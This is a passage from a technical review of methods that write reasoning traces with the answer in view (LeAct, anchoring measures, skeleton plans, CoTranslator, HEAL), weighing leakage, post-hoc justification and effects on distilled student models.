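For a good writer, though, $\rho$ can't be the same for every thought. The ideal writer would produce thoughts in the same proportions as rejection sampling, which draws thoughts from the student and keeps those that lead to the action. Bayes' rule then gives $\rho = e^{-\Delta}$, so the two factors cancel and every thought has the same weight. (The paper's appendix instead sets both factors to 1, which is only true if no thought makes any difference.) LeAct's training in step 4 is meant to bring the writer closer to this ideal. The closer it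 gets, the less the derivation supports ranking its thoughts by $\Delta$. Picking the highest-scoring thoughts may still produce a stronger student, but experiments would have to show that.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, start from the same derivation and keep the second factor. They found it very noisy, because it multiplies one ratio per token. If each token of a 300-token thought is 1% less likely without the answer in view, $\rho$ falls to about 0.05. So they use the geometric mean over the tokens, which is $\rho^{1/n}$ for a thought of $n$ tokens.

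This reduces the noise but also removes most of the penalty. If thoughts A and C are each 100 tokens long, their second factors become 0.99 and 0.96, and C again scores higher. Another part of the method looks more useful against leaks. Zhou and colleagues train the writer on thoughts that the student wrote without seeing the answer and that led to a correct answer, whereas LeAct's writer learns from its own explanations. However, *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning* notes that a better writer doesn't guarantee a better student, even with a KL penalty to keep the two close.

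### Explanations that give the answer away

Researchers who evaluate explanations met this problem years before LeAct. They often score an explanation of a model's output by how much it helps an observer predict that output, which is very close to $\Delta$. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan et al., 2026) tested such scoring with language models as observers. The observers predicted how a classifier would label short texts, with the labels disguised as "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on. An "explanation" that only revealed what each label stood for, such as "surgeon", scored higher than every real method of the same type, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

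*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a correction that first checks whether the observer can guess the output from the explanation alone. It then measures the benefit of explanations separately for those that give the answer away and those that don't, and averages the two results. LeAct could easily run the same check by showing the student the thought without the cards and seeing whether it can name the action. A thought that gives the action away isn't necessarily bad, because good reasons usually end in a conclusion. Human explanations in two datasets gave the answer away about 85% and 97% of the time.

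*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) avoids the problem by judging explanations on how much they help a student that receives none at test time. LeAct's selection step doesn't meet this standard, but its final results do, because the trained student has to write its own thoughts.

LeAct has two safeguards of its own. The first is the vague description, which keeps the solver's numbers out of the writer's prompt. But the writer and the student are the same model, and the student trains on the exact numbers, so the numbers can still reach the explanations. In one experiment, 93.6% of LeAct's explanations repeated the solver's frequencies word for word. The description also reveals which actions to prefer. An explanation that Yang and colleagues present as a good one discusses the cards and the opponent's bet, but it ends by paraphrasing the description, saying that the player should lean toward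 folding, mix in calls and rarely raise.

The second safeguard is a check on whether $\Delta$ rewards explanations for repeating the solver's numbers. Among later explanations, 21% in one Leduc game and 15% in another contained at least one of the solver's exact frequencies. Among explanations with positive scores, those containing an exact frequency scored lower on average than the rest, so copying exact numbers doesn't drive the scores. But the check detects only exact matches to three decimal places, and thought C in the table above would pass because it contains no numbers.

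### Useful thoughts with bad arithmetic

A thought can help the student match the solver even if its reasoning is wrong. Yang and colleagues' earlier draft included two instructive samples that they have since removed.

The first is the high-scoring explanation for the seven. According to it, given ten ranks and four suits, roughly 60% of the opponent's possible cards beat a seven. Of the 38 unseen cards, sixteen are higher than a seven and three others would pair the public three, so the true figure is exactly half. The opponent's bet might justify a higher estimate, but the next step is also flawed. By the explanation's own figures, a call needs a 33% chance of winning and the player has a 40% chance, which is an argument for calling, but its conclusion is that the player should mostly fold.

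The explanation's 60% and 40% are close to the solver's frequencies of 62% for folding and 38% for calling. One sample can't show where the numbers came from, but a post-hoc justification with its calculation fitted to the result would look like this. The explanation scored high because it moved the student toward the right frequencies.

The second sample is from Liar's Dice, in which two players each roll one die in secret and make claims about both dice. The player has rolled a three, so the opponent's claim that there are two fours must be false, and calling the opponent a liar always wins. The thought instead gives an 83% chance that the claim is false and a 69% frequency for calling. The draft lists the solver's frequency as 71% and presents the thought as genuine reasoning about probability.

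### Results on unseen states

Yang and colleagues compare LeAct with two other ways of learning from the same experts. One is imitation without thoughts, in which the student trains only on states and actions. The other is expert iteration, in which the student reasons forward from the state to an action and keeps the thoughts whose actions are closest to the expert's. This filter is a graded form of the matching in UI-TARS. LeAct and expert iteration start from the same partly trained student.

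The table shows three tests on material outside the training data. For Leduc, the students trained on half of the card ranks and played with the other half. Flop Hold'em is a much larger game, with about a billion possible states. In BuilderBench, a simulated robot arm stacks cubes, and the test covers 20 tasks that none of the frontier models used as experts had solved.

| Training | Leduc, divergence from solver | Flop Hold'em, divergence from solver | BuilderBench, share of cubes placed |
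|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 2.462 | 0.0321 | 0.4815 |
| Imitation without thoughts | 2.110 | 0.0145 | 0.3980 |
| Expert iteration | 2.071 | 0.0053 | 0.4361 |
| LeAct | 0.716 | 0.0019 | 0.5777 |

LeAct did best on all three, but its Leduc result is still far from the solver's. Yang and colleagues describe that result more as avoiding the worst failures than as clean transfer.

The students also played Flop Hold'em against each other, over 50,000 paired hands. The LeAct student beat the student without thoughts by 6.0 ± 1.3 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger forced bet) and the expert-iteration student by 6.2 ± 2.8. The student without thoughts also beat the expert-iteration student, by 4.1 ± 3.1, even though its strategy was further from the solver's. That last margin may be due to chance, but if it isn't, the student whose strategy is closer to the solver's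 doesn't always win.

Writing thoughts hurt the student on the smallest Leduc game and helped it on the largest. The usual measure on the smaller games is exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could win from a strategy, so lower is better. On the smallest Leduc game, with about 4,000 states, the student without thoughts reached 0.003 and LeAct reached 0.016. On the largest, with about 80,000 states, the student without thoughts reached 0.498 and LeAct reached 0.092. A student can apparently memorize the solver's answers for a small game but not for a large one. Expert iteration, which also writes thoughts, scored 0.501 on the largest game, so the benefit depended on which thoughts the student learned to write.

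### Does the selection do the work?

The most direct test compares two ways of picking from the same pool of explanations. On a Leduc game with about 47,000 states, a student trained on the explanation with the highest $\Delta$ for each state was clearly less exploitable than one trained on a random explanation. So $\Delta$ helps identify which explanations are worth training on. The test can't show whether explanations that give the answer away also tend to have a high $\Delta$, because training on those might beat a random choice too.

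A second experiment takes thoughts from either LeAct or expert iteration, then trains the student on either the solver's frequencies or the student's own, testing all four combinations. The student's exploitability was 1.67 at the start.

| Thoughts | Followed by the solver's frequencies | Followed by the student's own |
|---|---|---|
| LeAct | 0.157 | 1.057 |
| Expert iteration | 1.028 | 0.443 |

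Yang and colleagues write that only two combinations beat the starting point, LeAct with the solver's frequencies and expert iteration with the student's own, but by these figures all four did. The interaction is still striking, since LeAct's thoughts were much better than forward ones in the first column and much worse in the second.

They attribute this to whether the thought fits what follows it. A forward thought leads to the student's own choice, so replacing that choice with the solver's can leave a thought that supports calling followed by an instruction to fold. LeAct's thoughts support the solver's strategy, so the student's own frequencies can contradict them. If that is right, neither forward nor backward generation is better in itself, and a developer who combines thoughts from one source with actions from another may teach the student that its thoughts and actions needn't agree.

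The explanations that repeated the solver's numbers 93.6% of the time come from the first round of the weaker LeAct run in this experiment. The paper gives no such figure for the successful run, but its first-round explanations were probably similar, because both runs began with the same student and the choice of frequencies matters only once training starts.

### The robotics test uses a different score

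On BuilderBench, Yang and colleagues score how well the student's action matches the expert's instead of testing $\Delta$ itself. They do this because each run by the experts (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) contains a single action per step rather than a set of frequencies. An action of the right type on the right cube earns 1 point if its position is within a centimeter of the expert's, and less the further off it is. An action that matches only in type earns 0.1. A thought's score is the points the student earns with it minus the points it earns without it.

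Here too, the writer sees the expert's exact action, including its coordinates. Yang and colleagues argue that exact coordinates rarely recur, so memorizing them doesn't help. But a thought that quotes the coordinates could still score well because the student can copy them. This is harmless when the task already gives the coordinates, as in their sample, which lists the cube's target position. It matters more when the expert had to work out an intermediate position.

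*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar score without a backward writer. The student writes its own thought before each step and earns a reward based on how closely its action resembles the expert's. It never trains on a thought written by a writer that already knew the action. Even when all its attempts are wrong, it can learn from one that comes close to the expert's action.

The BuilderBench results are also less consistent than the headline figure of 0.5777 suggests. On the 26 tasks the experts had solved, LeAct's student placed the fewest cubes on an average attempt (0.353, against 0.502 for expert iteration and 0.545 for the starting point). It led only on the best of 64 attempts, with 0.885. It is odd for a student to do better on tasks its teachers failed than on tasks they solved, unless the two figures count attempts differently.

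### Whose reasons the student learns

Yang and colleagues describe LeAct as recovering the reasoning that an expert can't articulate. That description fits a frontier model that reasoned in words, but a poker solver has no such reasoning to recover. For the solver, the explanation that LeAct keeps is new text that helped this particular student predict the move. A different explanation might help another student predict the same move.

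Before the loop starts, the student learns to write about the game from examples by Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, so the solver isn't the only source of the student's reasoning. The solver then determines which of the student's explanations are kept, and does more to filter explanations than to teach them.

Wang and colleagues stay closer to the solver's numbers. They fit a decision tree to a commercial solver's frequencies and values, using more than 250 million decisions, and turn its branches into short rules about why similar hands call for different play. Across eight language-model setups, these rules cut the average distance from the solver's strategy from 0.211 to 0.100. Unlike a remark about a scary board, such a rule can be checked against the solver's values. The rules summarize what the solver does, not how it calculates. The researchers also use the solution for the hand in question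 to choose which hands to compare it with, so the choice may reveal something about that solution.

LeAct's score helps show what causes the student's choices, because the researchers compute it by changing the thought and checking whether the student's stated choice changes. WebSailor, PC Agent-E and OpenCUA never did this for their reconstructed thoughts. However, LeAct runs this check before the student trains on the thought. Training then shows the student the solver's exact frequencies for the same state, and in a small game the student can memorize them. It may then write a sensible explanation and produce the right frequencies without using the explanation to reach them. Changing the trained student's thoughts in the same way would reveal this, but Yang and colleagues report no such test.

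## Measuring how far a known answer steers the reasoning written for it

LeAct keeps explanations that make the expert's action easier to predict. Peng and colleagues treat nearly the same quantity as a warning sign, because a writer who already knows the answer may build the whole text around it. They call this dependence "anchoring," and their 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML defines three measures of it.

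The data are chat questions and answers, not agent trajectories. People typed the questions into LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, and the model Qwen3-Max answered them. It drafted several replies to each question, scored them, merged the best parts and repeated the cycle. The final reply comes without reasoning, roughly like a developer's log of a commercial agent's actions.

The formulas need only a question, a known answer and some text that connects them. For an agent, the history replaces the question, the action replaces the answer, and the thought replaces the reasoning. Scores from chat data don't carry over to agents, because a chat reply may run to several paragraphs and many other replies would have done just as well, whereas an action may be a single click on one of twelve icons. An action also produces an observation, which a developer would have to show the scoring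 model along with the action to detect hindsight leaks like those that WebSailor's method allows.

### Three measures of dependence

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "What can I use instead of salt in this stew?" and the answer is "Use soy sauce and a little pepper." Let $Q$ be the question, $A$ the answer and $R$ the reasoning a model writes to connect them.

Lexical dependence is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reasoning in the same order:

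$$A_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R, A)}{|A|}$$

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that the two texts share, with gaps allowed. The current version of the measure also filters out words that appear in the question, which in the example removes "use" and leaves six words. Suppose the reasoning is "The stew needs something salty, so soy sauce would work, and pepper could add some heat." It contains "soy", "sauce", "and" and "pepper" in that order, so it scores 4/6, or 67%. The sentence "Fermented soybeans in liquid form would be salty enough" scores zero, even though it describes soy sauce.

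Trajectory dependence measures how much easier the reasoning is to continue for a model that can see the answer. It uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v) \log_2 p(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. The measure is the average drop in entropy when the answer comes into view:

$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_t \Big[ H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

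Suppose the reasoning so far is "The stew needs some". Without the answer, the model gives "soy", "miso", "fish" and "lemon" a probability of 25% each, which is an entropy of 2 bits. With the answer, it gives "soy" 97% and the others 1% each, which is 0.24 bits. The answer therefore lowers the entropy by 1.76 bits. At the next token, "sauce" is almost certain either way, so the drop is close to zero. To save computing time, Peng and colleagues check only five points in each text, from 10% to 90% of the way through.

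Of the three measures, this one comes closest to the student's problem, since the student has to write the same words without the answer. But it misses changes that leave the entropy the same. If the model would confidently write "miso" without the answer and just as confidently writes "soy" with it, the score is zero even though the answer changed the word. The KL divergence between the two distributions would detect this, and Peng and colleagues report it as a check.

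Probabilistic dependence runs in the other direction. It measures how much of the answer a reader could recover from the reasoning. Let $\ell(A \mid c)$ be the average log-probability per token of the answer in context $c$. Then

$$A_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(A \mid Q, R) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\ell(A \mid Q)}$$

with negative values set to zero. If each token of the answer carries 2 bits of surprise on average after the question alone, and 1.5 bits after the question and the reasoning, then the reasoning has removed a quarter of the surprise and scores 25%.

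### Good reasoning also predicts its answer

The third measure can give about the same score to reasoning that derives the answer and reasoning that merely asserts it. If the question is what 17 times 23 is, the reasoning "17 times 20 is 340, 17 times 3 is 51, and together they make 391" makes the answer practically certain, so it scores near 100%, as good reasoning should. "The answer must be 391, since that is the product" scores about the same. The numerator of $A_{\text{prob}}$ is also LeAct's $\Delta$ divided by the length of the answer, so LeAct selects for what Peng and colleagues want to reduce.

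They reply that valid reasoning should help predict the answer to some extent, and that only a disproportionately high score suggests that the text encodes the answer. They add that the method with lower scores produced better students.

The baseline for judging what is disproportionate is reasoning that a model wrote without seeing the answer. This forward reasoning removed only 0.26% of the surprise in Qwen3-Max's reply, whereas plain backward reasoning removed 5.8%, so the backward texts do carry extra information about one particular reply. But good forward reasoning about an open question may also score low because it leads to a different good reply. On the multiplication problem, which has only one right answer, forward reasoning would score near 100% whenever it was right.

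An agent faces both kinds of case. At one step, several searches may be equally sensible, while at the next the agent may have to enter a sum that has only one correct value. No single cutoff for $A_{\text{prob}}$ could separate reasoning from justification in both cases.

### Telling the writer not to reveal the answer

Developers who use backward generation often tell the writer to hide the information it was given. For PC Agent-E, He and colleagues told Claude not to mention the red marks on its screenshots. Peng and colleagues tested how well such instructions work. They compared plain backward generation with a prompt that states three times that the model must not reveal or hint at the answer, and with a harsher prompt that adds a threat that a model that leaks anything will be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler." They also tested a fourth method, skeletons, which is their own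 remedy.

The table gives rescaled scores, not percentages, for about a thousand texts per method, with Qwen3-4B as the scoring model. Zero is the score for reasoning that a model wrote without seeing the answer, 50 is the median of the four methods, and scores are capped at 100.

| How the model wrote the reasoning | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain backward generation | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
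| Told not to reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Told not to, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction slightly reduced word overlap with the answer, from 41.9 to 40.2, but raised trajectory dependence from 47.5 to 52.5, meaning the text became harder to continue without the answer. If this holds for agents, banning phrases like "red box" may make the training data look cleaner but leave the student with thoughts that are harder to reproduce.

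The effect is modest, however. Before rescaling, trajectory dependence rose by about a tenth, from 31.5 to 34.7. The KL divergence rose by only 4%. With Qwen3-8B as the scoring model, the rescaled score rose only slightly, from 49.6 to 50.8.

In the February 2026 version, Peng and colleagues used a different second measure, based on how evenly uncertainty was spread over the text, and reported that suppression raised both that measure and probabilistic dependence. When they repeated the analysis with a cleaner baseline, they no longer found either increase. They replaced the old measure, which they said depended too much on length and formatting, with trajectory dependence. Their conference abstract still includes the old measure and both increases.

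The new measure is better suited because it directly compares a model that is given the answer with one that isn't. But the claim that suppression backfires now rests on that measure and closely related ones, which Peng and colleagues adopted after the earlier evidence had weakened. The safer conclusion is that the instruction left the texts about as dependent on the answer as before, and possibly more so.

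### The white bear

Peng and colleagues explain the increase with an analogy from psychology. People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more, and one theory is that they have to keep the bear in mind to check that they aren't thinking of it. Similarly, a model that must not reveal an answer may have to keep track of the answer to avoid it, and the answer then influences everything it writes.

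The current version of the paper calls this interpretation a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by looking inside the model. If it is right, then under suppression the model should attend more to the answer while it writes, and the answer should be easier to read off from its internal activations. Peng and colleagues leave these tests to future work.

Other research partly supports the analogy. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told language models not to mention a concept and found that it became more accessible right afterward. This rebound grew when longer or related text followed the instruction. But *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a forbidden concept was usually easier to recover from a model's internal states than one that never came up, and harder to recover than one the model was free to mention.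 Suppression left the concept in place but did not strengthen it overall, so the effect is weaker than the analogy requires.

Roundabout wording may be another, simpler explanation. A writer who must not say "soy sauce" has to describe it instead, perhaps as "a dark liquid made from fermented beans." After "a dark liquid made from", a model that knows the answer can guess what comes next much more easily than one that doesn't. Such wording would raise trajectory dependence even if the model never monitored anything.

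### Writing an abstract plan first

The remedy has the model write a plan, which Peng and colleagues call a skeleton, before it writes the reasoning. Each line of the skeleton has one of eight tags (plan, retrieve, infer, evaluate, summarize, backtrack, reflect or branch) and a short description of the step. The description may name an operation but not its result, so "calculate the ratio" is acceptable and "calculate 0.5" is not. The model then writes the full text with the skeleton as a guide:

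$$S \sim P(S \mid Q, A), \qquad R \sim P(R \mid S, Q, A)$$

where $S$ is the skeleton. For the stew, the skeleton might be to identify what salt contributes, list pantry items that contribute the same, check them against the other ingredients, and choose one.

The model sees the answer in both stages, so this is still backward generation. Following the plan is meant to reduce its need to rely on the answer.

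Skeletons lowered all three scores, with trajectory dependence falling from 47.5 to 33.3. Length doesn't explain this, since the skeleton texts were only about 23 tokens shorter than plain ones, out of roughly 350. They also stayed on topic. A model checked whether each text still pointed to the same kind of reply, with the same stance, and judged that 98.9% of them did, compared with 99.6% of plain texts.

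Peng and colleagues also classify a text as "reasoning" if it scores low on both trajectory and probabilistic dependence. This label applied to 54.8% of the skeleton texts and 38.0% of the plain ones. It depends only on the two scores, so it means that a text resembles forward reasoning in these respects, not that its steps are sound.

In one of their examples, a conversation about why some fans fixate on footballers' private lives, the plain text contains the claim that its own thought process "aligns perfectly with the structure and content of the assistant's provided response." A student is not given any such response. The skeleton text is instead based on what the user asked earlier in the conversation.

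The paper also includes a mathematical argument for skeletons. The information that the reasoning carries about the answer can't exceed what passes through the skeleton plus what the writer adds afterward:

$$I(R; A \mid Q) \le I(S; A \mid Q) + I(R; A \mid Q, S)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information one variable provides about another. Peng and colleagues can bound the first term. Each tag is one of eight, so it carries at most 3 bits, and the descriptions add little if they stay abstract. They acknowledge that they can't bound the second term, because the writer still has access to the answer.

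For an agent, even the bound on the first term offers little protection. Ten tags can carry at most 30 bits, which is a small part of the information in a long chat reply. But a choice among twelve icons takes fewer than 4 bits, so two tags could encode it. The argument therefore can't rule out a writer using tags as a code for short actions, though a writer wouldn't necessarily do so.

Another test suggests that the answer still mattered a good deal. Peng and colleagues had the model write again for the same question with a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the content words changed by 0.90 with plain backward generation and by 0.86 with skeletons. Some of that change would occur even with the same answer, since a model rarely writes the same text twice, but the difference between the methods is small.

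The first tenth of a skeleton text also made the answer more predictable by about twice as much as the first tenth of a plain text did, although both amounts were tiny. Only later did the plain texts make the answer more predictable than the skeleton texts did. Someone who reads an agent's thoughts would prefer the choice to emerge after the reasons for it.

The measures can also move in opposite directions. When Peng and colleagues asked for one paragraph of reasoning per line of the skeleton, trajectory dependence fell further, from 33.3 to 27.8, but probabilistic dependence rose from 40.8 to 44.1. This means the reasoning had become easier to write without knowing the answer, while the answer had become easier to guess from the reasoning. If the reasoning is good, both changes may be improvements.

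### What happened to the students

These scores describe the training data. To measure how the data affected students, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 100,000 chat questions with reasoning and answers. The writer of the reasoning was Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than any student. They also tried a distilled version of their remedy, in which they first trained the writer on examples of skeletons and reasoning.

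Two of the tests covered material unlike the training data. AIME 2025 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

| Reasoning in training | AIME, Qwen3-8B | AIME, Qwen3-32B | GPQA, Qwen3-8B | GPQA, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 70.0% | 73.3% | 58.1% | 64.1% |
| Plain backward | 33.3% | 56.7% | 49.5% | 60.6% |
| Told not to reveal the answer | 35.0% | 52.5% | 51.0% | 60.1% |
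| Skeletons | 40.0% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 62.7% |
| Skeletons, distilled | 44.2% | 59.2% | 56.6% | 65.2% |

After training on plain backward reasoning, Qwen3-8B solved 10 of the 30 AIME problems, down from 21 before. The experiment can't establish that learning from justifications caused the drop.

Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to their training questions, which came from ordinary chats and contained little mathematics at this level. Qwen3-8B had already learned to reason at length about such problems. If the training texts were about as short as the ones the researchers measured, four passes through 100,000 of them could have taught it to stop early, however the texts were written. Every trained student did worse on AIME, including those that learned from skeletons. The researchers did not run AIME on any student trained on forward reasoning, so nobody knows how far its score would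 have fallen.

The comparison between methods is more informative, because the students trained on the same kind of questions. With the skeleton prompt alone, the smaller student solved only two more AIME problems than with plain backward reasoning, and the larger student solved no more. The distilled version did better, reaching 44.2% with the smaller student. Part of that gain could come from the model that wrote the reasoning, which had trained on reasoning from the stronger Qwen3-Max.

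An ablation on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests where another model judges the replies, suggests that the plan itself helps. The distilled version scored 59.5, and plain backward reasoning scored 50.8. When the writer mixed the skeleton into the reasoning instead of finishing the skeleton first, the score fell to 52.2. But the benefit may not extend beyond chat, since *CoTranslator* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that skeletons did far worse than suppression when the training questions were mathematical.

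*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* includes the missing control, though with a different student model. Kim and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 correct solutions to mathematics problems. When the model wrote the solutions unaided, its AIME 2025 score rose from 37.9% to 40.0%. When it wrote them with a correct solution in view, the score fell to 12.7%. Because all the solutions were mathematical and correct, neither the subject nor wrong answers can explain the fall.

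Length might measure how far a known answer steers the reasoning. The unaided solutions averaged about 12,000 tokens and the guided ones about 2,000. As well as the answer, the guided model's prompt included a complete chain of thought that the model could condense.

In a separate test on 100 problems, Kim and colleagues varied what the model saw. They counted words such as "wait" and "maybe" as signs of uncertainty.

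| What the model saw | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The final write-up of a solution | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| The write-up and its chain of thought | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When the model could see the chain of thought, it used a third as many uncertainty words per token, so more than the length of its writing changed. The write-up also contained the answer, but seeing it alone hardly changed how the model wrote. Showing a writer only the answer may therefore do much less damage than the fall to 12.7% suggests. Peng and colleagues' writer is closer to the middle row of this table, since it saw a finished reply and no reasoning.

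Peng and colleagues compare forward and backward reasoning on ArenaHard, where the requests resemble the training data. A student trained on the best of three forward attempts scored 46.7, and one trained on plain backward reasoning scored 44.0. Some of that difference may come from choosing the best of three attempts, which can improve the data by itself, rather than from the direction of writing.

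## Turning answer-led reasoning into reasoning a student can reproduce

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared forward and backward reasoning under much tighter control. They took 935 mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had solved correctly both from the problem alone and when given the answer and asked for reasoning that reaches it. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of solutions.

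The copy trained on forward solutions scored 95.1% on MATH500, almost the same as before training (95.2%). The copy trained on backward solutions scored 78.9%. On AIME problems the gap was wider, 71.7% against 44.4%. The backward solutions' shorter length doesn't explain the loss, because a copy trained on forward solutions cut to the same length still scored 95.0%. Backward reasoning also hurt in programming, by 9.5 points on one benchmark, even though all the code in the training data passed its tests. On multiple-choice questions it made no clear difference.

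Most of the harm came from asking the model to argue toward the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it from scratch and state it only at the end, the student scored 90.7%. Two more neutral wordings gave 93.7% and 94.3%. A developer who has to show the writer an answer can therefore avoid much of the damage by not asking for a justification. WebSailor's developers did ask for one.

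### What forward attempts cost

The obvious remedy is rejection sampling, but it takes many attempts on hard problems. A problem that a model solves on 5% of its attempts takes 20 attempts on average. With a limit of 16 attempts, that problem has a 56% chance of entering the training data, and one solved on 1% of attempts has a 15% chance. A backward writer, which works from the answer, needs a single call in either case. The limit removes many of the hardest problems from the data, though it doesn't distort the solutions to any one problem.

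As a compromise, *STaR* used the answer only on problems the model had failed. When Lee and colleagues added solutions written this way to Qwen3-8B's forward ones, its score fell from 95.2% to 91.2%. That test was unlikely to show a benefit, because the model was already near the ceiling and was learning from its own solutions. But a weaker model also did slightly worse with the added solutions. Forward solutions alone had raised its score from 79.6% to 92.2%, and the combined set raised it to only 90.7%.

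Three methods from 2026 try to get more out of a known answer than this.

### CoTranslator: learning what a forward solution looks like

Tang and colleagues treat the problem as one of translation. For about 35,700 mathematics problems, they paired a backward solution with a correct forward solution, both written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They used these pairs to train a four-billion-parameter model to turn backward solutions into forward ones. Then they had DeepSeek write one backward solution for each of 285,000 problems and used the small model to translate them all.

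The translator learns $G(z \mid x)$, where $x$ is the backward text and $z$ is the forward text. It doesn't get the problem or the answer as separate inputs, so it has to work from what $x$ contains. If it had them, it could ignore $x$ and write its own solution or justification.

The translator still sees the answer, because the backward text ends with it. But it is trained to produce solutions that DeepSeek wrote without seeing the answer, including any false starts, so it learns to write that way instead of simply justifying the answer. If it learned this perfectly, its output would have the same distribution as rejection sampling. In practice, it also loses any information missing from the backward text, such as a requirement that a variable be a whole number.

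The table gives each student's average accuracy on six sets of competition mathematics. The backward prompt told DeepSeek not to reveal the answer until the end.

| Student | Rejection sampling | Backward, answer hidden | Skeletons | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.21 | 21.67 | 7.68 | 27.49 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.06 | 36.90 | 12.67 | 39.24 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 35.59 | 28.65 | 9.80 | 30.52 |
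| Qwen3-8B | 43.28 | 34.67 | 12.41 | 36.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.36 | 31.88 | 9.87 | 32.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 39.47 | 31.26 | 10.07 | 31.99 |

For the first student, translation did as well as rejection sampling with an estimated 35.9% of the compute, including making the pairs and training the translator. Tang and colleagues say translation retains 95.0% of rejection sampling's accuracy, but that figure covers only the two smallest students. For the other four, translated solutions retain 82% and untranslated backward solutions retain 80%. On AIME 2025, five of the six students did slightly worse with translated solutions than with untranslated ones.

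One possible reason is that the larger students learned from text written by a four-billion-parameter model instead of by DeepSeek. An eight-billion-parameter translator did no better, though Tang and colleagues tested it only with the smallest student.

Translation helped far more when the backward solutions were bad. Kimi-K3, the other teacher, tended to state the answer early and to mention the instruction to hide it. The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged only 7.44 after training on Kimi's backward solutions. It averaged 26.17 when trained on versions rewritten by the same translator, which had no further training.

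The rewriting model needed to be trained on the pairs first. When the researchers skipped that step and simply prompted the same small model to turn the backward solutions into a "more natural reasoning trajectory", a student's average fell from 17.63 to 7.39. With the pairs, it rose to 23.44. Pipelines that rely on a prompt to make reconstructed thoughts sound natural may therefore also harm the student, though the rewriting model in this test was very small.

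The main experiment used only problems that DeepSeek had already solved without being given the answer, because the dataset contains no others. The experiment therefore shows that translation can save computing time, but not whether it works on problems that the teacher never solves without help. Developers have the most reason to use the answer on those problems.

### Fewer visible shortcuts

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-6 Luna look for shortcuts in the solutions. A shortcut means using the supplied answer to skip part of the derivation, for example by plugging it into the assumptions or checking only that one candidate. For both teachers, the translated solutions contained fewer shortcuts and more complete, independent derivations, and the answer appeared later in the text.

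However, GPT-6 Luna's instructions allowed it to count a shortcut only when there was explicit evidence that the answer had come from outside. A solution passes if the writer picks a method because it knows where the method leads but doesn't say so. The translator learned from texts without such evidence, so it would remove the signs of a shortcut whether or not it repaired the reasoning. The students' better scores suggest that it did more than remove those signs, but they can't show how much more.

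### Why skeletons failed here

Skeletons, the abstract plans from the previous section, gave by far the worst results in the table. On chat questions, though, Peng and colleagues had used them to train better students, with lower dependence scores.

The difference probably comes from the training questions. A chat reply about football fans can follow a plan such as "identify the causes, compare them, summarize." In a hard mathematics problem, step 4 often depends on the result of step 3, which a skeleton may not mention. A plan made with the answer in view is also unlikely to include the wrong turns someone without the answer would take. Skeleton solutions may also be too short and confident, like the ones that did so much harm in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but Tang and colleagues don't report their length.

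If so, reasoning with a low dependence score is not necessarily worth learning from. It can score low because it derives the answer, or because it is too vague to depend on anything.

The prompt that threatens punishment also did badly, with all six students scoring 2.2 to 5.1 points lower than with the plain instruction to hide the answer.

### HEAL: helping the teacher where it got lost

In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) first have the teacher try each problem without the answer, then supply the answer only for problems it usually gets wrong. Their teacher, Qwen3-32B, made 30 attempts at each of 919 old AIME problems. If fewer than half were correct, it tried 30 more times with the answer in its prompt. If at most one was correct, the researchers also repaired some of the failed attempts.

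To repair an attempt, they look for where the teacher became unsure. They measure the teacher's average entropy over each step, find the sharpest rise within the first third of the text, and cut just before it. The teacher then continues from the cut, this time with the answer provided. The repaired solution therefore starts with forward reasoning and then works backward from the answer.

The answer tempts the teacher to jump to the conclusion, so Zhang and colleagues filter the results. For each step $s_t$ they compute

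$$R_t = \frac{\text{PPL}(s_t \mid q, s_{<t})}{\text{NLL}(a \mid q, s_{\le t}) + 0.01}$$

The numerator is the step's perplexity, which is high when the teacher would assign the step a low probability without seeing the answer. The denominator is the negative log-probability of the answer $a$ after the step, which is low when the answer has become nearly certain. Shortcuts tend to have a high numerator and a low denominator, so they score high. For example, an ordinary line of algebra with a perplexity of 1.5, after which the answer still has a negative log-probability of 2, scores about 0.7. An abrupt "so the total must be 36", with a perplexity of 6, scores 100 if it reduces the answer's negative log-probability to 0.05. The researchers give each solution the score of its highest-scoring step, ignoring the last two steps, and discard the fifth of solutions with the highest scores.

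This test catches assertions better than LeAct's $\Delta$ because it also measures how hard the step was to write without the answer. But a real insight can also score high, since it is surprising and can settle the answer at once. A writer who moves gradually toward 36 over ten unremarkable steps will get a low score.

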